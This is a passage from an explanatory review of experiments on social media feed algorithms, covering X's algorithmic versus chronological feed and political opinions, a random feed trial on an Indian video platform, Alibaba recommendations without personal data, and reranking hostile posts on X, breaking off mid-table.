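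This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 interactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies. They also did not change the weight of replies to see whether the mismatch shrank, and they say that future work must test the explanation causally.

Much of the publicity claimed more than the paper showed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that X serves more "ragebait" to Democrats, but the paper measured the values expressed in posts, and a post praising tradition can be calm. Stanford University's summary says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite. The direct evidence that the algorithm promotes angry posts comes from Milli and colleagues.

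The Stanford team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed according to values the user chooses. Epstein warned that such feeds could do little more than reflect people's tastes, much as the stated-preference feed did when it removed posts from the other side.

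## Switching X's algorithm on and off

In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid American X users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and then asked them about politics. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one had more conservative opinions on current issues than people who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched in the other direction did not become more liberal. The researchers think the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing after a switch to the chronological feed. If they are right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the 2020 Meta experiment did, can miss the algorithm's political effects.

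### Four groups of users

The polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel, and the researchers admitted those who said they used X at least several times a month. The surveys before and after the experiment were completed by 4,965 people. Their average age was 50, and 58% had a four-year degree. Democrats made up 46% of the sample, Independents 32% and Republicans 21%. Elon Musk bought X more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Donald Trump about a year after it.

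At the start, 3,759 participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off.

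X let users choose their feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help, but they couldn't set anyone's feed themselves. They offered participants $2.50 for using the assigned feed and returning for the final survey. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the participants whose feed could be checked directly through a browser extension, 89% were on the assigned one. The extension also recorded the first 100 posts in each of a user's two feeds. In addition, 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

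### Opinions after seven weeks

The table gives the averages for all four groups at the end of the experiment.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
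| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

All four differences between the first two groups are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. The confidence intervals for switching on are wide, however. The difference in views of Zelensky, Ukraine's president, is 7.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.8 to 13.0.

The second row measures the share of each person's priorities that were Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The share moves in steps of a third, so it probably covers each person's top three priorities. If so, the 4.7-point rise means that switching on the algorithm added about one Republican issue for every seven people. News reports instead described the result as a 4.7-point rise in the chance of prioritizing such issues.

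The researchers also combined related questions into indices and reported the effects in standard deviations. A positive effect on an attitude means more conservative or pro-Kremlin answers.

| Outcome | Switching on (95% interval) | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
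| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 |

In Dolan (2026), *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls the effects on political opinions small by the usual standards but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people use these feeds for years. The experiment can't show whether the effects would keep growing.

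The researchers asked the attitude questions only in the final survey, so they could not observe individual participants changing their minds. The "shift" is a difference between groups that random assignment had made similar at the start. This is a sound way to measure an effect, but the two groups that started on the chronological feed had about 600 people each, so some of the difference could have existed before the experiment. The researchers reduced this risk by adjusting for party, age, education, use of X and other traits from the first survey, and the results barely changed.

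Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. The affective polarization index covers only 3,337 people, evidently because the gap between feelings toward one's own party and the other can't be calculated for most Independents. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, says the feed changed how people ranked issues and interpreted events within their existing political identities, without moving them to another party.

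Independents may have been important to the other results. When the researchers split the sample by party, switching on the algorithm changed the views of Republicans and Independents but hardly changed those of Democrats. They warn that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. One measure also had little room to change among Democrats, very few of whom considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable under either feed.

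### Testing the asymmetry

A significant result for switching on and a null result for switching off don't by themselves prove that the two effects differ, because switching off could have moved opinions back by the same amount without the experiment detecting it. But the switch-off experiment had three times as many people, and its estimates are more precise. For the index of all policy and news attitudes, the estimate is 0.017 with a P value of 0.453 (the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no effect). These numbers imply a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. An equal and opposite effect would be −0.12, far outside that interval.

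The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is also uncertain, so a better test adds the effects of switching it on and off. The sum would be zero if switching off exactly reversed the effect of switching on. Gauthier and colleagues include a formal version of this test in their methods. A rough version using their published estimates gives a sum of 0.141 for the attitude index, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry in political attitudes.

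For engagement, the effects of switching the algorithm on and off sum to 0.085, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.21, so the difference in their sizes could be due to chance. Switching the algorithm off may reduce people's use of X by as much as switching it on increases it.

The averages for the four groups also suggest that the algorithm's effect persists. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people who had started on the chronological one gave much the same answers as people who had been on the algorithmic feed all along. For example, 40.9% and 41.0% had a negative view of Zelensky. Only the group that stayed on the chronological feed gave clearly different answers. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm changed opinions within weeks and the change then lasted, but that would also mean that years on the feed had added little to the effect of the first seven weeks. The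 match could also be a coincidence, because the people who started on the chronological feed differed from those who started on the algorithmic one.

The evidence that the effects last without the algorithm is indirect, because the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. People who had used the algorithm before the experiment kept their opinions for seven weeks without it, and people who had just started using it followed accounts whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Several reports give the impression that the experiment did switch the algorithm on and then off, including a Nature Asia press summary that says the effects endure once the algorithm is removed. T-invariant's *Social Networks*, an interview with Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, has "irreversibly" in its headline, but in the interview she says the researchers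 cannot tell how long the effect lasts.

The asymmetry also surprised the researchers. Widmer told Dolan that they had expected some effect on political attitudes, but not one so clearly in a single direction. An unexpected finding needs replication more than a predicted one does, especially when its explanation comes from the same data.

### What the two feeds contained

The extension collected about 268,000 posts from each kind of feed. Llama 3, a language model, labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account behind it, and the researchers compared samples of these labels with those of human annotators. The percentages below are shares of all posts, and the categories overlap.

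| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one, but it still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Out of every 100 posts, the algorithm added two or three conservative posts and one liberal post. The largest change was that it removed 15 posts from news outlets. Milli and colleagues had seen the same drop in news posts on a smaller scale a few months earlier, when Reuters almost disappeared from the algorithmic feeds they collected.

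Popularity differed even more. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A few very popular posts inflate both averages. The median post, which is more typical, had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed.

The algorithm's preference for conservative posts continued after 2023. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run 1,120 X accounts for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each agent had one of 14 invented personalities, based on census data and a survey of political types, and chose which posts to like and which accounts to follow. The For You feed showed the agents more right-leaning posts and more toxic posts than the Following feed did. It did not significantly increase left-leaning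 posts overall, and it reduced them for the right-leaning agents. An audit with AI agents can't measure how the feed affects people's opinions, but it doesn't require volunteers to install an extension.

X may have changed since the 2023 experiment. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose 138% after he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts gained visibility over progressive ones. Someone had tried to assassinate Trump that day, so interest in the news could explain some of the jump. A rerun of the experiment in late 2024 might have found a larger or smaller effect.

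Neither study can show whether X favoured conservatives on purpose. An algorithm that only maximizes engagement would also promote conservative posts if users reacted to them more. Zhuravskaya thinks the two explanations cannot be told apart without internal records from X. She does see a hint that conservative posts are more engaging, because the algorithm also promoted left-wing activists but users did not respond by following them.

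### From a recommended post to a lasting follow

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people start following because of the algorithm and still follow after switching it off. Suppose Dana has always used the chronological feed and follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day. She switches to the algorithmic feed, where she sees popular posts by conservative activists she had never heard of, and she follows three of them, who each post ten times a day. If she then returns to the chronological feed, the algorithm's recommendations will be gone, but 30 of the 230 posts in her feed each day, or 13%, will come from the three activists.

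There is evidence for each step before the return to the chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more posts from activists. Participants the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed then followed a larger number of conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and conservative activists (by 0.18) than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The number of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed was not significantly higher. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts people followed.

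The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could also compare the chronological feeds of participants who had been switched to the algorithm with those of participants who had stayed chronological. The share of conservative posts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the switched group (interval 2.6 to 15.5). That is about three times the difference between the same person's algorithmic and chronological feeds, which the researchers estimate at 2.9 points. The new follows may have changed people's feeds more than the ranking did, although the interval includes 2.9, so the two effects could be equal. The researchers found no such difference between the groups' feeds from before the experiment.

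These results come from small subsets of the sample. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the other participants, fewer than 150 of them had started on the chronological feed. The follows data cover 556 people who started on that feed. People who agree to share their account names or install an extension may also be less wary of X than those who refuse.

More important, the researchers did not randomly assign the follows. They know that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the first change caused the second. The algorithmic feed itself might have made people more conservative, and they might have followed the activists as a result. Opinions can also last without reinforcement. Someone persuaded by a post that the Trump investigations were unfair may still think so after the posts stop. To separate these explanations,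 researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, then switch it off and hide the newly followed accounts from half of the participants. If the follows sustain the change in opinion, only that half should drift back toward their earlier views.

Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and Independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. The algorithm changed the mix of posts more for Democrats, but Republicans and Independents were the ones whose opinions shifted. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that people can mostly be persuaded when they are already in doubt, which fits a good deal of earlier research. The decline of major news outlets in the feed could also have contributed. When T-invariant asked her whether that decline or the feed's shift to the right was the cause, she said that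 the two happen together and that finding out which matters more would take an experiment with an algorithm that researchers control.

Switching the algorithm off increased posts from liberal news outlets by 0.50 standard deviations and from conservative ones by 0.28, and reduced posts from liberal activists by 0.23. The share of conservative posts did not change significantly. The large increase in professional news therefore had no measurable effect on opinions in seven weeks, unless the drop in posts from liberal activists offset it.

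The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the persistent follows explain the asymmetry. The paper says only that they help explain it, which is as much as the evidence supports.

### People who had chosen the chronological feed

Random assignment makes each effect trustworthy by itself, but not a comparison between the two, because the researchers measured them in different groups. They measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among people who had turned away from X's default, and the effect of switching it off among people who had mostly kept it.

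The two kinds of user differed modestly in ways that the researchers could measure:

| At the start of the experiment | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 51.6 | 50.1 |
| White | 82% | 77% |
| College education | 63% | 56% |
| Used X for hard news | 73% | 68% |

Gauthier and colleagues checked in two ways whether the asymmetry arose because different kinds of people had started on each feed. First, they reweighted the people who had started on the chronological feed to match those who had started on the algorithmic one, and vice versa, and the asymmetry remained. Second, they used traits from the first survey to predict how likely each participant was to have started on the chronological feed. If these traits caused the asymmetry, people who resembled chronological users should have reacted more like them, whichever feed they had started on, but they did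 not.

Neither check covers traits that the survey left out, such as autonomy and a desire for control, which the paper mentions. Someone who looks for a setting to control their feed may also choose carefully which accounts to follow, and the algorithmic feed offers such a person many new candidates. A user who never touches the settings might scroll past the same activists without following any. In that case the algorithm would have had little effect on default users, so switching it off would change little. The experiment can't distinguish this from a lasting effect on default users, who made up three-quarters of the sample.

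Many of the people who started on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, because Twitter had introduced ranking seven years earlier and made it the default. The paper calls the effect one of "initial exposure", but for many participants it may have been a second exposure. If a few weeks of exposure have a lasting effect, these people should already have shown it when the experiment began, and switching them back to the algorithmic feed should have had less effect. However, the algorithm had changed since Musk took over, and people who dislike a feed enough to leave it may also clean up the list of accounts they follow, so a second exposure could still have affected them.

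Dropouts are a smaller concern because almost the same share of people failed to finish the experiment on each feed (21.9% on the chronological and 21.7% on the algorithmic). The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how large or small an effect could be if the people who dropped out had unusually high or low scores, and concluded that dropouts had not produced their results.

Self-reporting matters more for some findings than for others. Opinions have to be measured by survey. Participants knew which feed they had, but the researchers didn't tell them the hypotheses, and few would have guessed that they were expected to view Zelensky less favorably. The engagement measure is weaker because participants reported their own use of X, whereas Meta could record minutes of use. The data on feed contents and followed accounts don't depend on participants' memory.

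The outside experts Science Media Centre Spain consulted generally considered the study rigorous but had reservations about how far it applies. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that all the participants were already regular users, so the study doesn't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the conservative direction of the effect may have resulted from what was popular on X at the time. On a platform or in a country where left-wing posts attract more engagement, the same kind of algorithm could move people to the left.

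### What this means for the Meta result

On X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching it on did. A null result for switching off is therefore compatible with an algorithm that has already influenced its users. This weakens a common interpretation of the earlier null result from switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram, which many people took as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes. Quattrociocchi calls the two studies complementary, and Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, takes them together as evidence that persuasion varies with the platform, the population and the moment.

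However, the Meta result is not evidence of an earlier influence, because it would look the same whether Facebook's algorithm had changed people's politics years before 2020 or had never done so. There are also reasons to doubt that the explanation from X applies to the Meta result.

Apart from advertisements, Facebook's feed in 2020 came almost entirely from sources that users had already chosen. Users could still discover new sources, for instance when a friend reshared a post from an unfamiliar Page, but the feed had far fewer opportunities than X's For You feed to introduce them to activists. If persistence depends on users following strangers whom the algorithm recommends, it should have been weaker on Facebook.

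The two studies also measured different things. Meta's best-known null result is that switching the algorithm off did not reduce affective polarization. On X, switching the algorithm on did not increase it, so lasting follows are not needed to explain the Meta result. The algorithm on X did change opinions about the issues of that summer. The Meta surveys also asked about policy, but their issue polarization scale measured how far apart people were, and the average opinion can move to the right while that distance stays the same. For example, if every user moved two points to the right on a 100-point immigration scale, the average would shift by two points but the gap between Democrats and Republicans would not change.

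Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in the deactivation experiments, because leaving Facebook cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Leaving reduced issue polarization in 2018 and may have moved people away from Trump in 2020, which is the direction one would expect from the X results. But people who leave also lose their friends' posts and their Groups, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the accounts that an algorithm led people to follow.

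A more direct test would be to switch on Facebook's algorithm for people who had been using the platform without it. Gauthier and colleagues call for such evidence from other platforms.

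## Replacing personalized posts with random ones in India

A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, some of which the user may have found through an algorithm. Aarushi Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a random feed that ignored both whom users followed and what they had clicked on before. In the first month, Indian users with this feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts than users who kept the personalized one, but they spent about a third less time on the platform. They shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw, so their sharing of toxic posts fell by less than their exposure.

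The full paper dates from March 2025. Kalra, now an economist at Oxford, still listed it as a working paper in April 2026, under the new title *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behavior*.

### A random profile for each user

The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to hide its identity, has about 200 million monthly users and resembles TikTok, which India banned in 2020. Influencers make most of the posts, many of them religious messages or "good morning" greetings. Users rarely follow one another. They scroll through a "trending" feed and forward posts over WhatsApp to people they know, which the study counts as sharing.

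In February 2023 TipTop gave the random feed to about 2 million randomly chosen users and kept about 6 million others on the personalized feed as a control group. The platform's terms of service allow such tests, so TipTop did not need volunteers, and participants did not know about the experiment. Kalra analyzed 231,814 of the participants, all Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. The random feed stayed on until the end of the year, but the results on behaviour cover only 10 February to 10 March.

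TipTop's ranking software represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, and each post as a matching list. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and ranks posts by the total. For users in the treatment group, TipTop replaced the list learned from their behaviour with a new random one each day, drawn from a range around the control group's average.

Suppose the software used only two tastes, humour and devotion. One user has 0.9 for humour and 0.1 for devotion, while the average user has 0.4 and 0.6. The user's own profile puts jokes at the top of the feed. A random profile might be 0.43 and 0.58 on Monday and 0.38 and 0.61 on Tuesday, and both would put prayers first. (The real numbers don't correspond to such clear categories.)

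The software still ranked posts for the random feed, but for an invented user with roughly average tastes, so some posts were more likely to appear than others. The posts that the treatment group saw had 58% fewer views on average than those the control group saw, although ranking for average tastes might be expected to favour popular posts. Kalra's explanation is that the random profiles didn't represent any actual user's tastes.

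### Toxic posts and time on the platform

Kalra counted a post as toxic if its text scored above 0.2 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. The study is mainly about hatred of India's Muslim minority, but Perspective also flags sexist and homophobic posts. Kalra therefore repeated the analysis with only political posts, because most of the toxic ones are anti-Muslim, and found that exposure to toxic political posts also fell.

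| Average per user in the first month | Personalized feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | 4.6 | Down 35% |
| Posts seen | 247 | 211 | Down 14% |
| Toxic posts seen | 18.8 | 13.8 | Down 27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | Down 35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | Down 20% |

The fall in time spent is larger than the one-fifth drop among Facebook users when Meta gave them a chronological feed, but the estimate is imprecise for such a large sample, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 52%. A few users with extreme recorded times may explain the imprecision. When Kalra split the sample into five groups, the estimates for two had margins of error of about five hours, while time fell by 25% to 31% in the other three.

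The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Kalra, attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to people with a taste for toxic posts using the platform less. The averages in the paper suggest that the change in the mix of posts mattered just as much. Users saw 14% fewer posts, and the toxic share of those posts also fell by about 14%, from 7.6% to 6.5%. Together these produce the 27% fall in toxic exposure (with less rounding, 0.856 × 0.856 ≈ 0.73).

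The size of the effect also depends on the definition of toxic. Kalra chose a low cut-off to miss few hateful posts, which meant accepting many false alarms. Measured against the judgments of Hindi-reading students, the cut-off had an F1 score of 0.39, which combines the fraction of hateful posts caught with the fraction of flagged posts that are hateful. If the cut-off caught nearly all hateful posts, only about one in four flagged posts was hateful.

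The toxic share of posts seen fell by only about 5% with a cut-off of 0.3, and rose by about 10%, from 0.30% to 0.33%, with a cut-off of 0.4. Kalra considers these results consistent with the main one, but they suggest that the random feed mostly replaced mildly toxic posts. The number of extremely toxic posts per user probably changed little, because people saw fewer posts overall.

### Users with a taste for toxic posts

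Kalra divided users into fifths by the share of toxic posts in their feeds in December, before the experiment. Because the personalized feed reflects past behaviour, this share is a rough measure of users' taste for such posts. The table shows changes under the random feed relative to the personalized one.

| Toxic share of feed in December | Toxic posts seen, personalized feed | Change in toxic posts seen | Change in all posts seen | Change in toxic posts shared |
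|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.6 | Up 35% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Second fifth | 15.0 | Up 5% | Down 6% | Not significant |
| Middle fifth | 21.2 | Down 24% | Down 17% | Down 16% |
| Fourth fifth | 28.0 | Down 33% | Down 14% | Down 27% |
| Highest fifth | 37.6 | Down 49% | Down 23% | Down 34% |

The random feed gave everyone roughly the average user's mix of posts, so people who had been seeing few toxic posts saw more. Personalization had been keeping toxic posts away from two-fifths of these users. The group that had seen the fewest saw three more toxic posts a month with the random feed but did not share significantly more of them.

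The heaviest viewers of toxic posts cut their viewing most, but this may be because the random feed also took away their favourite songs, jokes and religious posts. On Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 100,000 users each that reduced the visibility of offensive content alone. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited or how much they read and posted. This makes the loss of personalization a more likely reason for the fall in use on TipTop, although Nextdoor's users and posts are very different.

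In a follow-up survey of 8,387 participants, treated users who had seen many toxic posts before the experiment reported spending more time on other video apps, but the evidence is borderline (P = 0.06). The survey found no difference between the treatment and control groups in political attitudes, such as support for a wealth tax, and the results rule out differences of five percentage points or more.

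### How users offset the change

Users' exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their sharing of them fell by only 20%. The average user's ratio of toxic posts shared to toxic posts seen rose by 18%, even though users became much less likely to share posts in general. In the highest fifth, the ratio rose by almost half, from 3.4% to 5.0%. For example, someone who forwards one political rant a week to a WhatsApp group may still do so when the feed shows five rants instead of ten.

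There is weaker evidence for Kalra's claim that users also sought out posts that the feed no longer supplied. Treated users made about 15% more searches per post viewed but viewed 14% fewer posts, so their total number of searches was probably about the same as before. Posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of views and 0.004% of shares, far too few to explain the change in sharing. Almost all of the offset came from users choosing differently among the posts the new feed gave them.

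The offset was also small in absolute terms. If the sharing rate had not changed, the average user would have shared about 0.35 toxic posts in the month instead of 0.38, so the offset amounted to about one extra toxic post for every 30 users.

To explain this behaviour, Kalra built a model in which people care about two things when they share: their own tastes and what they believe is acceptable among people like them, which they infer from the feed. Let p be the toxic share a user would choose from taste alone, and q the toxic share of the feed. The toxic share of the posts the user passes on is then

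s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the feed's influence. At θ = 0 the user follows taste alone, and at θ = 1 the user copies the feed. People in the model also view fewer posts when q differs from p in either direction. A platform that wants as many views as possible therefore sets q equal to p, giving each user as much toxicity as that user likes.

Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.27. For example, a user with a taste for 10% toxic posts might see 200 posts on the personalized feed, 20 of them toxic, and share 20, two of them toxic. If the feed's toxic share is halved and the totals stay the same, the user sees ten toxic posts and shares about 1.8 of them. The toxic share of the posts they share falls only from 10% to about 9%, while their chance of sharing each toxic post they see rises from 10% to 18%.

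The random assignment did not measure θ directly, because all treated users saw about the same share of toxic posts. Kalra instead compared changes in treated users' sharing with what they had seen in December, assuming that their sharing habits would otherwise have stayed the same. If that assumption held, a test in the control group should have produced a coefficient of 1, but it produced 0.82, with an interval from 0.64 to just under 1. If people with unusually toxic habits drift back towards the average on their own, some of that drift could be counted as the feed's influence, which would make the estimate of 0.16 too high.

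One month may also be too short for tastes to change, and feeds may have more influence in other areas. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomized experiment at Spotify in which more personalized recommendations also changed what people looked for on their own.

Kalra used the model to simulate feeds that mix random and personalized posts for users with a strong taste for toxic content. With 60% random posts, toxic sharing fell mainly because the posts these users shared became less toxic. With 80% or more, it fell mainly because they used the platform less. TipTop did not test these mixtures, so the percentages depend on the model being right.

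### What a random baseline measures

A random feed draws from the platform's whole pool of available posts, whereas a chronological feed is limited to accounts the user has chosen. On TipTop, users add about 2 million Hindi posts to that pool each day.

Suppose 8% of all posts on a platform are hateful, and one user follows only cooking accounts. A chronological feed would show this user almost no hateful posts, while a feed drawn uniformly at random from all posts would show 8%. If a political group then doubled the number of hateful posts, the random feed's share would rise to about 15% for everyone (16 of every 108 posts), but this user's chronological feed would stay the same. An algorithm that showed this user 4% hateful posts would look harmful compared with the chronological feed and protective compared with the random one.

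Kalra argues that random posts are a better test of what users want than posts from accounts they follow, because users choose those accounts according to their own preferences. Random selection removes that influence, so differences in what people share are better evidence of their tastes. But ranking still influenced which posts were available to select. About 99% of TipTop's users kept the personalized feed, so creators still had a strong incentive to make posts that did well on it.

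TipTop's random feed also differed from a purely random draw because the software still scored posts against a profile. Kalra notes that a user's chance of seeing a toxic post did not equal the toxic share of the pool. A purely random draw could have produced a larger or smaller change than 27%.

### Shopping without personal data

Laws increasingly restrict the use of personal data in recommendations, and some require platforms to offer feeds without profiling. To see how such rules might affect online shopping, Tianshu Sun and colleagues ran an experiment with 555,800 customers of the Chinese platform Alibaba (*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*). Half of the customers saw home page recommendations made without their personal data, such as past clicks and purchases. According to USC Marshall's summary of the study (2023), their click-through rate on recommended products was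 75% lower than the control group's, and the value of their purchases was 81% lower.

Losses on the home page can be larger than the loss to the whole shop, because customers can still search for what they want. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), who also report on 555,800 customers of a large shopping platform, found that less relevant recommendations led people to search significantly more, though this made up for only part of the change. These customers turned to search more readily than TipTop's users did, perhaps because shoppers usually know what they came for.

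CKGSB, Sun's business school, reports that without personal data, Alibaba's algorithm recommended about 280,000 different products instead of 4 million, and that the top 1,000 made up 90% of recommendations. Niche merchants lost the most. USC Marshall says large, well-known merchants were not significantly affected, but AAP's *CKGSB Professor Quantified Value of Personal Data in E-Commerce*, a press release from the school, reports that leading sellers' sales fell by 79%. Large sellers therefore probably gained a bigger share of much smaller total sales. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns.

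Neither Alibaba's generic home page nor TipTop's random feed used the individual's history, but Alibaba's page gave more of its space to a few products, while TipTop's feed showed people posts that were less popular. A niche seller or little-known creator could therefore lose exposure under a generic feed like Alibaba's and gain it under a random one.

Personalization matters less on some other services. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that ranking by popularity would reduce engagement on Netflix by 12%, with moderately popular titles losing the most. The estimate comes from a model that the researchers checked against a randomized experiment. When a news site personalized the order of its articles for 34 days, the click-through rate rose by 14.6%, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025). Popular films and major news stories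 interest many people, so a generic ranking can work fairly well for them, whereas few of Alibaba's millions of products are useful to any one customer.

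## Ranking feeds for goals other than engagement

The random feed in India showed people fewer toxic posts, but it also took away the songs and jokes they liked. A platform could instead keep a ranked feed and change its objective, moving hostile posts down while keeping the rest of the feed personal. Two research teams tried this during the 2024 US election campaign, using browser extensions that did not need the platforms' cooperation. Both found that Americans became slightly less hostile towards the other party, which had not happened when researchers gave people chronological feeds.

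### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 American X users for ten days each in summer 2024, all of them Democrats or Republicans who had installed the researchers' extension. When a participant opened the For You feed on a computer, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model identified the political ones and checked each for eight features. These were hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance and a biased view of politicized facts. A post with at least four counted as hostile. A post that just insulted the other party might have only one or two, and would stay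 where it was.

The researchers left every feed unchanged for three days, then ran two experiments in parallel for seven days, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 participants, the treatment moved hostile posts down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling far enough. In the second, with 529 participants, the treatment added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, about one for every 30 posts. These posts came from other participants' feeds.

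Before the change, about 17 of the 158 posts participants saw each day were hostile. Moving them down the feed cut exposure by 91% compared with the control group, and adding more raised it by 23%. The table shows the effects on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
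| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes measured after the experiment with three to three and a half years of growth in American polarization. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, and neither treatment changed how calm or excited people felt. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

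The intervals for the final survey barely exclude zero. An experiment with this level of precision would detect a true effect of two degrees only about half the time, mostly when chance made the effect look larger. The real effects may therefore be smaller than the estimates. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which would rarely happen by chance.

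The two effects are about the same size, even though the first treatment removed roughly four times as many hostile posts as the second added. Perhaps a few new hostile posts in prominent places matter more than familiar ones further down. The intervals are also wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other.

The evidence on engagement is less reassuring than the summaries suggest. Neither treatment significantly changed visits, time on X, likes or shares, but people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. The experiment was too small to show whether the reduction in hostile posts caused these differences. In a longer experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on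 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

X had no say in this research. Experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which companies rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Stanford University (2025) reports that the team has released its code so that others can build their own rankers.

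### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook and Reddit in a larger project, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve how people treat each other, then tested three of the entries and two simpler rankers of their own on 9,386 American desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. Two-sevenths of the people who signed up kept the platforms' normal ranking as a control group.

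The project calls a post "bridging" if it helps people get on across a divide.

| Ranker | Rule |
|---|---|
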